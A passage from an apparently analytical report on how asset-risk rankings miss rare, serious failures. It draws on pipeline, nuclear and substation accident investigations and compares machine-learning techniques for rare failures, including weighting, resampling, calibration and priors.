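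Large gas pipelines rupture too rarely for one operator to run a test like Nishinomiya's, so much of the evidence on pipeline risk rankings comes from audits of how operators produce them. These audits mostly cover index scores and expert judgement, not learned models.

Since 2004, US operators of gas transmission lines have had to run "integrity management" programmes where a rupture could harm many people. An operator identifies the threats to each segment, such as corrosion, faulty welds and careless digging, then estimates the risk and uses the result to decide which segments to assess first. After three major accidents, including the San Bruno explosion of 2010, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reviewed these programmes in *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015). The Board concluded that the programmes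 had kept down failures from corrosion and from defective pipe or welds, but it found no evidence that incidents overall had declined in the areas the programmes covered.

Operators could choose among four ways to estimate risk: expert judgement, relative scoring, scenarios and probability models. The Board said nobody knew whether the four were equally good for safety, and recommended that the regulator find out.

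The Board also warned about operators ruling out threats. An operator that decides a threat does not apply to a segment can leave it out of the assessment, and if the decision is wrong, defects can go undetected. The effect on the ranking is the same as when a learned model gives a failure mode zero probability because its training data contains no examples of it.

Another common weakness was the treatment of threats that interact. Suppose an index gives one segment 2 points for an old weld defect and 2 for large pressure swings, and gives another segment 5 points for shallow burial. Adding the points ranks the shallow segment higher, 5 to 4. But pressure swings can make a weld defect grow until the pipe ruptures, so the first segment may be much more dangerous than its scores suggest. PG&E's damaged insulator and missing rod were also interacting threats.

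In 2020 the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, published *Pipeline Risk Modeling*, a guide to the available methods that favoured models that estimate probabilities and losses in real units over those that produce only relative scores. The difference matters for rare threats because an index can limit how much one threat adds to the total score. If it allows at most 5 points out of 100 for weld defects, a segment with the worst possible weld can rank below one with slightly poor scores for everything else. A model in real units has no such limit, but it needs a probability of weld failure, which is often the hardest number to estimate.

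The guide was not binding, but in August 2022 the regulator issued a rule that tightened the legal requirements. Operators must analyse each threat and each combination of threats that interact at the same place. They must also allow for uncertainty in their models and data, and check that their results are consistent with their own and the industry's past failures. That last check should expose a model that gives low scores to segments like those that have already ruptured. It will be less useful for finding models that underrate a kind of failure the industry has not yet had.

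### Training on the serious event

In these tests, each learned model did well at predicting the kind of event it was trained on. The manhole model, trained on serious events, predicted fires and explosions, and the water models, trained on leaks, predicted leaks. None of the results shows a model trained on common, minor failures predicting rare, serious ones.

That pattern fits the idea that the training target matters, but does not prove it, because manholes and water mains differ in too many other ways. To test the idea directly, researchers could train two models on the same manholes, one on serious events and the other on every recorded event, and compare how each ranked the manholes that caught fire or exploded the following year.

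The model trained on every event might even perform better, because it would have far more examples and because minor and serious events in manholes often have the same cause, failing insulation. A separate target seems more justified for trunk mains, since a slow leak in a small pipe may have little in common with the sudden burst of a large one. PG&E's ignition model also supports using a separate target, since it predicts ignitions well but utilities have not shown that they can predict where catastrophic fires start.

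Choosing the serious event as the target also takes work, as the trouble tickets showed. If the New York team had relied on the dispatchers' codes, the model would have learned to predict a category that experts did not recognise as serious. The approach also requires some serious events to learn from. Con Edison has a few every year across tens of thousands of manholes, but a company with 500 relief valves and no burst vessels could use only near misses as its target.

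## Accident investigations in which the warning had been ranked low

Unlike a forward test, an accident investigation starts with equipment that has failed and works back to what its owner knew and how urgent the owner thought the problem was. Investigation reports are therefore useful for explaining how a warning came to be ranked low, but not for estimating how often that happens. In the five cases here, from 2002 to 2025, none of the investigators blamed a learned model. The owners relied on engineering estimates, scoring systems, leak grades and people's judgement.

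### A reactor that ran for six more weeks

In late 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was worried about cracked nozzles, the tubes through which control rods enter a reactor's thick steel head. Such cracks had turned up at all the other US plants like Davis-Besse, in Ohio, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The NRC's staff prepared an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by December 31.

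The owner, FirstEnergy, resisted. At a public meeting on November 28, it presented a revised probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely an accident is. It also promised to shut the plant down on February 16, 2002, according to NRC's *Status of the Staff's Review*. The staff agreed to wait, but the NRC's inspector general later concluded that officials had "strong justification" to order an earlier shutdown, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002).

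In March 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten almost through the reactor vessel's six-inch head, and the plant stayed shut for more than two years, according to CBS News. The head held, so this was a near miss. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

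The delay probably caused little of the damage. The acid would have had to corrode an eighth of an inch of steel a day to remove six inches in the 47 days between the two shutdown dates. Most of the hole must already have been there, and the reactor ran with it for those extra weeks.

GAO found that the risk estimate the NRC used was flawed and too low. Even that estimate was above the level of risk the agency generally accepts and supported shutting down, so a better estimate might not have changed the decision. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether a plant should shut down. It borrowed guidance meant for changes to operating licences, did not always follow it, and generally did not document how it had applied it.

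The inspector general attributed the delay largely to concern about FirstEnergy's finances, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The commission rejected most of the inspector general's report. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the commission's chairman, Meserve (2003), called one of the five findings partly correct and the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". NRC (2004) also objected that a draft of the GAO report lacked balance.

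### A pipe ranked high but checked for the wrong fault

On September 9, 2010, a 30-inch PG&E gas pipeline ruptured in a residential part of San Bruno, California, leaving a crater 72 feet long, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011). Eight people died. The NTSB traced the rupture to 1956, when PG&E moved part of the line and installed a substandard, badly welded section. The defects were visible at the time, but the company's quality control missed them.

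Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission later criticized PG&E's method of ranking pipeline risks. PG&E (2012) replied that the criticisms were differences of expert opinion and had no bearing on the accident. It said it had ranked the segment as high priority and assessed it with the first half of the pipelines covered by the federal rules. If that is right, a low ranking did not delay the work.

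But PG&E had chosen external corrosion direct assessment, a method for finding corrosion on the outside of a pipe that is not designed to find bad welds. PG&E also argued that before San Bruno the industry considered cyclic fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated changes in pressure, a negligible threat to gas pipelines.

The San Bruno accident came from a pipeline defect that went undetected for 54 years. It shows a weakness in ranking whole assets, because a segment can rank first and still get an inspection that cannot detect its defect.

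The NTSB judged both PG&E's integrity management programme and the company's own assessment of it ineffective. It also blamed state and federal regulators for exempting existing pipelines from pressure tests. These tests do not require anyone to predict correctly how a pipe will fail, and the NTSB said they would probably have found the defects.

### Two gas leaks that could wait

Atmos Energy knew about the leaks that destroyed three homes in Jackson, Mississippi, in January 2024. Its technicians grade underground leaks by the amount of gas in the soil, its distance from buildings and its chance of reaching them. Grade 1 leaks are hazardous and need immediate repair. The NTSB's *Atmos Energy Corporation Natural Gas-Fueled Home Explosions and Fires* (2026) gives these histories for the two leaks:

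| | Bristol Boulevard | Shalimar Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Leak found | November 17, 2023 | December 1, 2023 |
| Grade | 2: not hazardous yet | 3: expected to stay nonhazardous |
| Next check due | Within 6 months | Within 15 months |
| Repair due | Within a year, or 15 months at most | Within 36 months |
| Explosion | January 24, 2024, after 68 days | January 27, 2024, after 57 days |
| Losses | One death, one injury, one home | Two homes |

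Three days after a contractor found the first leak, the homeowner on Bristol Boulevard smelled gas and called Atmos. A technician located the same leak, left its grade unchanged and told the homeowner that he was safe. The homeowner and his wife kept smelling gas but did not call again before the explosion, which killed her. An Atmos manager told investigators that repeated complaints often led to a quicker repair, so a second call might have sped up this one.

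Both grades followed Atmos's procedures when they were assigned, but ground conditions then changed. Jackson stands on clay that shrinks in drought and swells in rain, and over the years this movement had pulled the pipes partly out of their couplings. Heavy rain in January then probably saturated the soil and pushed the gas towards the houses. Each grade reflected where the gas was in November or December, but Atmos used it to decide how many months the leak could wait.

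Atmos already had a stricter rule in Kansas, where technicians had to check grade 2 leaks every week during drought, flooding or other bad soil conditions. The NTSB concluded that the Kansas requirements could have prevented both accidents. As written, though, the weekly-check rule would have covered only the Bristol Boulevard leak, because the Shalimar Drive leak was grade 3.

The company also had a risk model, separate from the leak grades. It divided the network into squares 2,000 feet on a side, scored the likelihood and consequence of each type of threat, and labelled some squares high-risk. Neither accident site was in a high-risk square. Atmos had no installation records for about 63% of its service lines in Mississippi. As a cautious default, the model gave lines with missing data extra weight, but when most lines get the same kind of increase, it does little to show which are most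 dangerous.

Investigators also mapped the 182 hazardous leaks that Atmos had repaired in Jackson in 2023 and found that few were in high-risk squares. This is a rougher check than the forward tests on manholes and water mains. Judging the ranking would require knowing what share of the network those squares covered. If they held 5% of the pipe and 20% of the leaks, for example, the model did fairly well given how little pipe it rated high-risk.

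The NTSB wants Atmos to replace this relative scoring with a model that estimates probabilities. That might help, but the missing records would limit the new model too. The NTSB had already recommended, after a fatal explosion in Dallas in 2018, that Atmos account better for threats that degrade pipes over time. It closed that recommendation in 2023 because Atmos reported improving the model, including how it accounted for shrinking and swelling soil. Investigators did not establish why the improved model still did not flag the two sites.

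The investigators found that the probable cause was an inadequate leak management programme, which left known leaks unrepaired for at least eight weeks, and that the integrity management programme contributed. Atmos has since cut the repair deadline for both leak grades to six months and now rechecks leaks every 30 days. Both explosions happened sooner than the new deadline would have required repairs. The 30-day rechecks would have allowed two visits to Bristol Boulevard and one to Shalimar Drive before the explosions, compared with nine and eight under the weekly checks that the NTSB recommends. Federal and state reviews of Atmos were still open in March 2026.

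### A moisture reading from 2018

Late on March 20, 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. The fire cut power to 71,655 customers and led Heathrow Airport to close. The closure disrupted more than 1,350 flights and almost 300,000 passengers, according to *National Grid 'failed to fix substation fault that shut Heathrow'* (Sweney, 2025).

The most likely cause of the North Hyde fire was moisture in a bushing, an insulated connection that carries high-voltage current into the transformer. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), the official review by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, found that the transformer's owner, National Grid, had sampled the oil in that bushing in July 2018. The result was in category 1, the worst, which the company's guidance defined as "an imminent fault". Under that guidance, the transformer should have stayed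 out of service until someone replaced the bushing or took other precautions. Staff entered the reading in the company's online system, but nobody acted on it in the six years and eight months before the fire.

The transformer scored 12.7 on National Grid's scale, which runs from 0 for a new transformer to 100 for one at the end of its working life. The score leaves out bushings because crews can replace them separately. Leaving them out makes sense for deciding when to buy a new transformer, but a planner who used the score to decide which transformer needed attention would have passed over this one.

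National Grid also kept postponing the transformer's basic maintenance:

- In October 2021 it gave the time to other work with higher risk.
- In October 2022 a problem on a neighbouring transformer got in the way.
- In September 2024 a defect at another substation meant that North Hyde had to stay in service.
- A slot in May 2025 moved to November to make better use of the company's resources.

The fire happened before either of the last two dates. A 2023 policy change had also lengthened the normal interval from four years to five, which postponed the due date by a year to March 2024.

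Each postponement had a reason, and National Grid staff still surveyed the transformer every three months for radio interference and unusual heat. Those surveys could not detect moisture, though they might have picked up its effects. The last ones, in December 2024, found nothing wrong, and the next were due three days after the fire. Basic maintenance did not include sampling the bushings, so doing it on time would not necessarily have prevented the fire. NESO considered the postponed maintenance a missed opportunity because the transformer would have been switched off, and the bushings could have been sampled then.

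Other weaknesses at the site increased the damage a fire could do. Two transformers from 1968 stood close together with no fire barrier between them, and the fire suppression system had been out of order since at least 2022. National Grid assessed the overdue maintenance and the broken suppression system separately and had no process for combining such risks across a site. The fire damaged the second transformer's equipment, and 28 minutes later the whole substation lost its supply. It is uncertain whether a working suppression system would have made a difference.

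National Grid has since begun reviewing its oil-sampling process and results. It also promised to cooperate with an investigation that the energy regulator, Ofgem, opened in July 2025.

### The burned board behind a new breaker

PG&E's Mission substation in San Francisco caught fire on December 20, 2025. More than 120,000 customers were without power at the peak, and the last of them waited three days to get it back. PG&E hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause.

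On November 2, a circuit breaker at the substation had failed a high-voltage test during its eight-year service. The breaker's arms reach the live connections through holes in an insulating board behind it. Staff reported burned spots and warping on the board but classed the damage to the compartment as minor. Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026) includes photographs of the damage from that day.

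The only work order was for water damage to the breaker. Crews installed a spare breaker on November 16, wiped the front of the board and vacuumed the compartment. They did not remove the board, so nobody inspected or cleaned its back. The compartment failed 34 days later. Exponent concluded that electricity had most likely broken through along the board's surface, where the board touched the breaker's arms, and that moisture and dirt had probably contributed.

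The old breaker and the spare both had maintenance records, but neither set included a recent check of the compartment where the fire started. A full breaker service also includes checking the compartment for moisture, dirt and corrosion. PG&E had serviced the spare in July while it was standing on the floor, so staff marked those checks as unavailable. They never finished servicing the old breaker because it failed partway through.

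PG&E did miss its own deadline for one related repair. Inspectors reported broken belts on the basement ventilation fans in December 2023 and twice in 2024, but PG&E did not finish repairing the fans until January 2026. Exponent found the building prone to damp but did not establish how much the fans mattered.

PG&E said it had seen no warning of an imminent fire, according to SFist, while the city attorney said the company had known about damaged equipment and failed to deal with it. In May 2026, Exponent's investigation of the root causes and the state's investigation were both still under way.

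### How the rankings failed

| Case | Rating before the event | Was the failure mode in the ranking? | How the work came to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Risk above the usual limit, but accepted | Cracks were; corrosion of the head probably was not | Decision |
| San Bruno | High priority | Not in the inspection that PG&E chose | Missed defect |
| Jackson | Grades 2 and 3; neither site in a high-risk square | Yes, but poorly | Long deadlines set by rule |
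| North Hyde | Worst moisture category; health score of 12.7 out of 100 | Not in the health score | Maintenance by decision, the bushing by default |
| Mission | "Minor" damage | The board had no job of its own to rank | Default |

Davis-Besse was the only case with a published finding that someone had calculated the risk and underestimated it. More often, the calculation left out the part that failed. PG&E's internal reviewers had found a similar gap in its risk models for minor substation equipment five months before the Mission fire. Correcting a probability does not help if the ranking omits the dangerous item, so a first check on any ranking is to list what it leaves out.

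In Jackson, everyone knew that gas under a house can kill, but the grades understated how likely a leak was to get worse.

At North Hyde, the information needed to estimate the risk was split between Heathrow and National Grid. Heathrow knew that losing one of its three supply points would stop operations for many hours, and that reconfiguring its network would take 10 to 12 hours. It considered such a loss unlikely because it trusted the wider grid. National Grid had a reading that indicated such a loss was more likely, but told the review it had not known how the loss would affect the airport. Neither organization could therefore multiply probability by consequence, and neither could a model fitted to only one organization's data.

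None of the five is a clear case of quiet deferral. The closest is North Hyde's maintenance in 2021, but planners openly postponed it in favor of higher-risk work and rescheduled the job. The bushing and the insulating board were left in place because nobody created a job to replace them.

### Would a model trained on past failures have done better?

Nobody has tested this, so any answer is an inference. A learned model would have been most likely to succeed in Jackson. Atmos repaired 182 hazardous leaks there in one year, enough to be useful as training examples, and two of its managers knew from long experience that couplings often failed in cycles of dry and wet weather. A model with leak records, soil maps and daily rainfall could probably have learned the same pattern. It would have needed to predict which minor leaks become hazardous rather than which ones explode, because explosions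 are too rare to train on.

National Grid's fire record would have been a misleading guide to the risk at North Hyde. The company had had no fires in transformers and similar oil-filled equipment for five years, and its last fire in a transformer already in service was in 2013. It had money for advanced continuous monitoring, which might have detected the fault, but it chose sites using factors such as the age and past performance of their equipment, and North Hyde did not qualify. A model trained on the same history could easily have excluded North Hyde too, whereas the company's simple rule about category 1 readings gave the right answer in 2018.

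The Mission records would have been even worse training data. Up to February 2019, inspectors had made 5,168 entries about the insulators and conductors in the substation's 12,000-volt switchgear, all reporting no problem. After that, they made an entry only when they found something wrong. A model trained on this data would learn that the insulation almost never fails, and for the later years it could not distinguish a sound part from one nobody had looked at closely. A language model given the work orders would not have done much better, because the only order described a wet breaker, not a burned board.

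Davis-Besse's own history would have been little use in predicting cracked nozzles, but records from similar reactors would have made them look very likely. Predicting the hole in the reactor head would have required examples of corrosion that severe. At San Bruno, no model could have used the bad weld as a predictor unless someone had recorded it, and a model trained mainly on leaks from corrosion would probably have led to the same kind of inspection that PG&E chose. In these two cases, the better remedy was to open the reactor for inspection or pressure-test the pipe.

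### Warnings that came to nothing

These five accidents were chosen because each had a missed warning or opportunity, so they cannot show what share of accidents had one, or what share of warnings lead to accidents. Investigators seldom count the warnings that proved harmless, though Jackson is a partial exception. On the morning of the first explosion, Atmos had 289 known leaks open within five miles of the city, all graded nonhazardous, and two of them led to explosions. When the company rechecked the 228 grade 3 leaks, it found that five met the criteria for grade 1 and another 29 met those for grade 2.

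About 85% of the grade 3 leaks still deserved their low grade. Atmos then repaired them, so no one knows how many would eventually have become dangerous. The selective-labels problem therefore affects accident investigators as well as models.

Clearing the whole backlog may have been more practical than it looked. In the 15 months after the explosions, Atmos found 2,206 leaks inside the city limits and reported repairing all of them, about 34 a week. At that pace, it could have fixed the 289 open leaks in roughly two months. But Atmos was under intense scrutiny during those 15 months, and most operators could not sustain that pace everywhere.

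Hindsight also makes the North Hyde reading look clearer than it would have looked at the time. An engineer who came across it in 2023 would have seen that the "imminent" fault had not occurred in five years, and could have taken the reading for a false alarm. Overdue maintenance was also common. In May 2025, 108 of National Grid's 805 transformers were outside their normal maintenance cycle. Such transformers very rarely catch fire, so a planner who postponed work on one could reasonably expect that it would not.

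The burned board at Mission might have passed an electrical resistance test. Exponent examined two boards from other compartments that had similar burns but had not failed. Their resistance was in the billions of ohms, with no meaningful difference between damaged and undamaged spots. Those boards may have been in better condition than the one that failed, and moisture could have changed the result, so Exponent recommended testing boards while they are damp and dirty.

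National Grid may already have the missing count for bushings, because it is checking all its recorded oil samples to see whether staff took the required action. If it published the results, engineers could see how many other category 1 readings were not acted on and how many of those bushings failed.

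## Training models that do not lose rare failures

In most of those accidents, the ranking left out the part that failed, and no change in training could have added it. When a failure mode does appear in the data, modellers can change how much a model learns from it by penalizing missed cases more heavily, adding examples, training a separate model for it, or minimizing the worst losses instead of the average loss.

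Most direct tests on maintenance use one simulated dataset, AI4I 2020, which holds 10,000 records of milling machines. About 3.4% are failures. Because the dataset's creator wrote the rules for when each kind of failure occurs, researchers know what a perfect model could and could not predict. They do not have such rules for real plants, so methods that do well on this dataset still need to be tested on plant data.

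### Charging more for a missed failure

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all records, so a few failures among thousands of healthy machines count for little. Cost weighting multiplies each record's error by a weight:

weighted loss = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) × ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here f(xᵢ) is the prediction for record *i*, yᵢ is what happened, and ℓ is the error. The weight w is larger for failures and is often inversely proportional to their frequency.

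A planner can get much the same effect by training normally and acting on lower probabilities. If a false alarm costs *c* and catching a failure saves *b*, an alarm pays for itself when the probability of failure exceeds

c/(c + b).

*A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* assigns a cost of $25,000 to a missed failure and $500 to a false alarm, a ratio of 50 to 1. A failure caught in time still costs $5,000 to repair, so catching it saves $20,000. Raising an alarm therefore lowers expected cost when the probability of failure is above 500/20,500, or 2.4%.

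Weighting failures more heavily in training and using a low threshold both account for the high cost of missing a failure, so a planner who does both counts that cost twice. Giving failures a weight of 40 multiplies the model's predicted odds of failure by about 40, which moves the right threshold from 2.4% to 50%.

This probably explains why tuning the threshold didn't improve logistic regression in the benchmark. With balanced weights and a 50% threshold, the model cut costs by 51.7% compared with repairing machines only after they failed. The threshold that minimized costs on the training data did slightly worse on the test data, cutting costs by 50.7%. Balanced weights had already multiplied the odds by about 29, so the 50% threshold corresponded to a true probability of 3.3%, close to the ideal. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best, catching 64 of 66 failures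 with 207 false alarms and cutting costs by 70.8%.

However, a single average failure cost is unsuitable for decisions about disasters. Suppose a $5,000 job would remove, for a year, the hazard from either the pump seal or the relief valve discussed earlier. A seal failure costs $20,000, so the seal job is worth doing only if the probability of failure is above 25%, and the actual probability is 20%. A valve failure costs $50 million, so the valve job is worth doing if the probability is above 1 in 10,000, which it is, at 1 in 8,000 based on the near-miss records. Under the benchmark's single threshold of 2.4%, the seal job would be done and the valve job would be skipped.

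Weighting each failure by its loss is better in principle, but a weight of 2,500 on burst vessels has no effect if the records contain no bursts. A single recorded burst would outweigh all 1,000 recorded seal failures combined, and the model would fit whatever was peculiar to that vessel, such as its age or site.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

When a model is too simple to fit every training record, the weights on those records determine which errors it makes. A large neural network may be able to fit them all, so the weights have less effect.

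Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of pictures a network labelled "dog". When the researchers removed many examples of one animal, the networks predicted the other more often, and weighting did not correct this.

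The arithmetic is fairly simple. Let *m* be the margin by which a network gets an example right. Under the usual logistic loss, the error for a large margin is about e^(−m), and

256 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 5.5)).

A weight of 256 is thus equivalent to subtracting 5.5 from the margin. If training continues after the network fits all the training data, the margins keep growing and a fixed 5.5 matters less. Penalizing large network parameters limits that growth, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect. But the size of that effect then depended on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the consequences of a failure.

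Later work explains the fading and narrows the conditions under which it occurs. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of the training process. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the earlier demonstrations all used losses with exponential tails, like the one above. If the loss shrank as 1/m instead, a weight of 256 would have the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, and that effect would not fade.

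In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on images of handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of two others. Without re-weighting, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With re-weighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their theory, training ends at the same point with or without re-weighting, so the benefit depends on stopping in time. A maintenance modeller would choose when to stop by checking records held back from training, which may contain only two or three of the failures that matter.

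Giving rare failures more weight in training can lose its effect, mainly in neural networks that process photographs, vibration signals or text. A logistic regression with a dozen predictors can't fit every record of a real fleet, so the weighting still affects the model.

### Copying failures and inventing new ones

Resampling changes the training data instead of the loss. Undersampling discards healthy records until the classes balance, and oversampling repeats the failures. SMOTE, the best-known method, invents failures by picking a recorded one, x₁, and a similar one, x₂, and placing a new record at a random point between them:

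new record = x₁ + λ(x₂ − x₁), with λ between 0 and 1.

These methods are popular partly because researchers tend to score them at a fixed 50% threshold. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) compared SMOTE with plain training on a large collection of datasets. On a score that balances the share of each class a model gets right, SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the comparisons. On AUC, which measures only how well a model orders cases, it did better in 49.7%. Resampling mostly makes a model predict failure more often, which does little to improve the order of a priority list.

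In *A Comparative Study of Imbalance-Handling Methods in Multiclass Predictive Maintenance*, Alnahhal, Tabash and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of model on the simulated milling data. They trained each kind in four ways: with no correction for imbalance, with examples of every failure type repeated, with examples of only the two rarest types repeated, and with weighting. They scored every failure type separately, which few studies do. The training data contained only 34 tool-wear failures, and the three test sets contained 24 in total.

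| Model and treatment | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Tool-wear failures found, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, none | 0.842 | 0.51 | 0 |
| XGBoost, all failures repeated | 0.762 | 0.57 | 2 |
| XGBoost, two rarest repeated | 0.714 | 0.55 | 4 |
| Logistic regression, none | 0.729 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, two rarest repeated | 0.636 | 0.56 | 12 |
| Logistic regression, weighted | 0.614 | 0.67 | 11 |

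XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, had the best macro-F1 with no treatment for class imbalance but found no tool-wear failures. F1 combines the share of failures a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and macro-F1 averages this over the classes. Alnahhal and colleagues conclude that finding rare failures lowers overall performance.

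Part of that loss looks like an artefact of how the score was calculated. Untreated XGBoost found nothing in two of the seven classes, so its average could not exceed 5/7, or 0.714, even with perfect results on the other five. The published 0.842 is possible only if the calculation left out those two classes. A model would then score higher if it missed a failure type completely than if it found one case of it. Balanced accuracy, the average share of cases found in each class, counts all seven classes, and weighted logistic regression ranks first on that measure.

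Every published score for XGBoost was the same with and without weighting, to the last decimal place. This suggests the weights never took effect, so the result is weak evidence about weighting.

The hardest class was "random failures", with 15 training examples. Only one type of model found any, detecting two out of nine, and Alnahhal and colleagues suggest that fewer than 20 examples may be a practical limit for detection. But according to the benchmark, the dataset generates these failures with a fixed probability of 0.1%, whatever the sensors show, so more examples would not make them predictable. Tool wear failures are partly random too. Of 120 tools that reached their wear limit, chance decided which 46 failed and which the operator replaced in time. A good model would give such a tool roughly a 40% chance of failing, which would put it near the top of a priority list. If the tool then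 failed, a test that scores only the most likely label would count the failure as missed.

Lazanas and Kampouropoulos (2026), in *Breaking the Homogeneity Assumption*, used the same simulated data to test a more elaborate way of generating extra failure records. They trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates records and another scores how realistic they are. One version had a single generator for all failures, and another had four, one each for tool wear, overheating, power failure and overstrain. They then trained a random forest on the original and generated records together.

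The forest scored 0.857 on PR-AUC with four generators, 0.825 with one, 0.752 with SMOTE, and 0.835 with class weights and no invented records. PR-AUC summarizes how many alarms are correct as the model catches more of the failures. The gain over class weights is small for a test set with about 51 failures, and it took 14 hours of computing. At the standard threshold, the number of failures caught rose from about 30 to 45, and false alarms rose from none to about 34. Lowering the weighted forest's threshold might have done the same, but this was not tested.

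They also did not report results by failure type, so it is unclear whether the tool-wear generator helped with tool wear. The generator learned from only about 32 real cases. It can produce examples that fall between those cases, but it has no information about a kind of wear that none of them showed.

Resampling can make a test misleading as well. If a modeller generates synthetic failures before setting aside the test records, near-copies of test cases end up in the training data. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications make this mistake. They cite a review of more than 20 studies of premature birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data before resampling.

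### How resampling spoils the probabilities

A model trained on half failures and half healthy records learns that failure is as likely as not. If the real share of failures is π, balancing the data multiplies the odds that the model reports by about

(1 − π)/π.

For a failure that affects 1% of machines, that factor is 99.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the effect with logistic regression. They used real records of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about a fifth of them malignant, and simulations with rarer outcomes. On the real data, every method ranked patients about equally well, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80. After resampling, though, the predicted odds of cancer were around four times too high. In simulations with 1% of cases positive, they were at least 90 times too high, as the formula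 predicts.

Inflated probabilities do no harm when a planner sorts one group of assets by one model's output, because the order stays the same. They can change the order when the planner multiplies them by losses and compares jobs from different sources. Suppose the plant trains its seal model on balanced data. A typical seal then gets a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.20, and its expected risk rises from $4,000 to $10,000. The valve's expected risk stays at $6,250 because it comes from test records. Balancing the data, which was meant to help with rare failures, therefore moves the seal ahead of the valve.

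A model can also overestimate rare failures. If the plant balances the data separately for each failure mode, a typical asset scores about 50% for every mode, however rare. Multiplying those scores by losses then ranks jobs almost entirely by how bad the failure would be.

Modellers can often correct the damage by dividing the odds by the same factor, or by refitting the probabilities to unbalanced data. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, this removed nearly all of the overestimate. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested two kinds of tree model on five public datasets. SMOTE did little harm there, but on the most unbalanced dataset undersampling raised the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from under 1 percentage point to nearly 40. Refitting removed most of the harm. Dividing the odds by a fixed factor worked for undersampling but not for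 SMOTE, which also changes what a typical failure looks like.

Intharah and colleagues, however, describe simulations in which refitting could not always repair the probabilities. They also cite a comparison on real records of more than 600,000 patients, in which resampling consistently worsened calibration without improving the ranking. They audited 71 studies of resampling, and none had measured calibration.

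For a list ranked by expected risk, it is safer to train the model on the records as they are, check the predicted probabilities, and then multiply them by the losses. Resampling might still be worth testing if it improves the order of the rare failures themselves, as long as someone corrects the probabilities before multiplying them by the losses.

### A model and a prior for each failure mode

Training separate models for rare and common failures keeps the common ones from dominating, but leaves less data for each model. A prior based on physics, expert judgement or experience with similar equipment can make up for some of the missing data.

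The benchmark includes a model of this kind. Its builders, who work at the company Causify AI, wrote an equation for each of four failure mechanisms. The chance of a tool-wear failure, for instance, depends only on how long the tool has been in use. The model then combines the four probabilities:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄).

The model's training data recorded whether a machine had failed, but not why. On one test set, the model still identified the cause of all 62 failures from heat, power or overstrain. It detected three of the seven tool-wear failures and gave the right cause for one. It cut costs by 66.4%, slightly less than the random forest did, but it also identified what the crew needed to fix.

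This is close to a best case because the equations follow the documented rules that produced the simulated data. Engineers seldom know a real machine that well, and if they get a mechanism wrong, the model may assign failures to the wrong cause with high confidence.

The choice of prior matters more as failures get rarer. The benchmark used a loose prior for each mechanism's baseline, which puts the probability for an average machine between about 12% and 88% before any data. With thousands of records and around 100 failures of most types, the data outweigh this prior. For the relief valve, which has 5,000 asset-years without a failure, the same prior gives a most likely failure rate of about 1 in 750 a year. This is 13 times the Jeffreys estimate and higher than the upper bound from the rule of three.

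An informed prior can do better. Earlier, shrinking ten valves in corrosive service towards the company average gave them an expected risk of $4,900 a year, when the true figure was $50,000. Suppose a corrosion engineer instead starts from a rate of 1 in 2,000 for such valves and gives that judgement the weight of 1,000 asset-years. After the same 100 clean years, the estimate is

0.5/(1,000 + 100), or 1 in 2,200,

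and the expected risk is about $22,700. That is still too low but much nearer. The weakness is that 100 clean years would have moved a bad guess just as little.

Similar equipment can supply the prior too. Benamirouche and colleagues adapted their shared model to each of their ten simulated test refrigerators by maximizing

fit to its own records − (distance from the shared model's parameters)²/(2σ²).

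A small σ keeps the new model close to the shared one, and a large σ lets the refrigerator's own data take over.

The shared model detected 36 of the new refrigerators' 59 failures, with 24 false alerts. After adaptation it detected 54, with 13 false alerts, and warned of failures about four days ahead on average. But each of the ten refrigerators had four to nine failures, and the paper describes no separate records for testing the adapted models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from testing the adapted models on failures they had already trained on. The shared model's 36 of 59 is a better guide to performance on equipment that has never failed, but even that is optimistic, because the researchers chose an alarm threshold for each refrigerator to suit the results. On one refrigerator the shared model's AUC was 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

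### Fitting the largest losses

The methods so far mostly concern how likely a failure is. Extreme-value models estimate how large a rare event could be from the largest events on record. A standard approach is to choose a high threshold *u* and fit a curve only to the losses above it:

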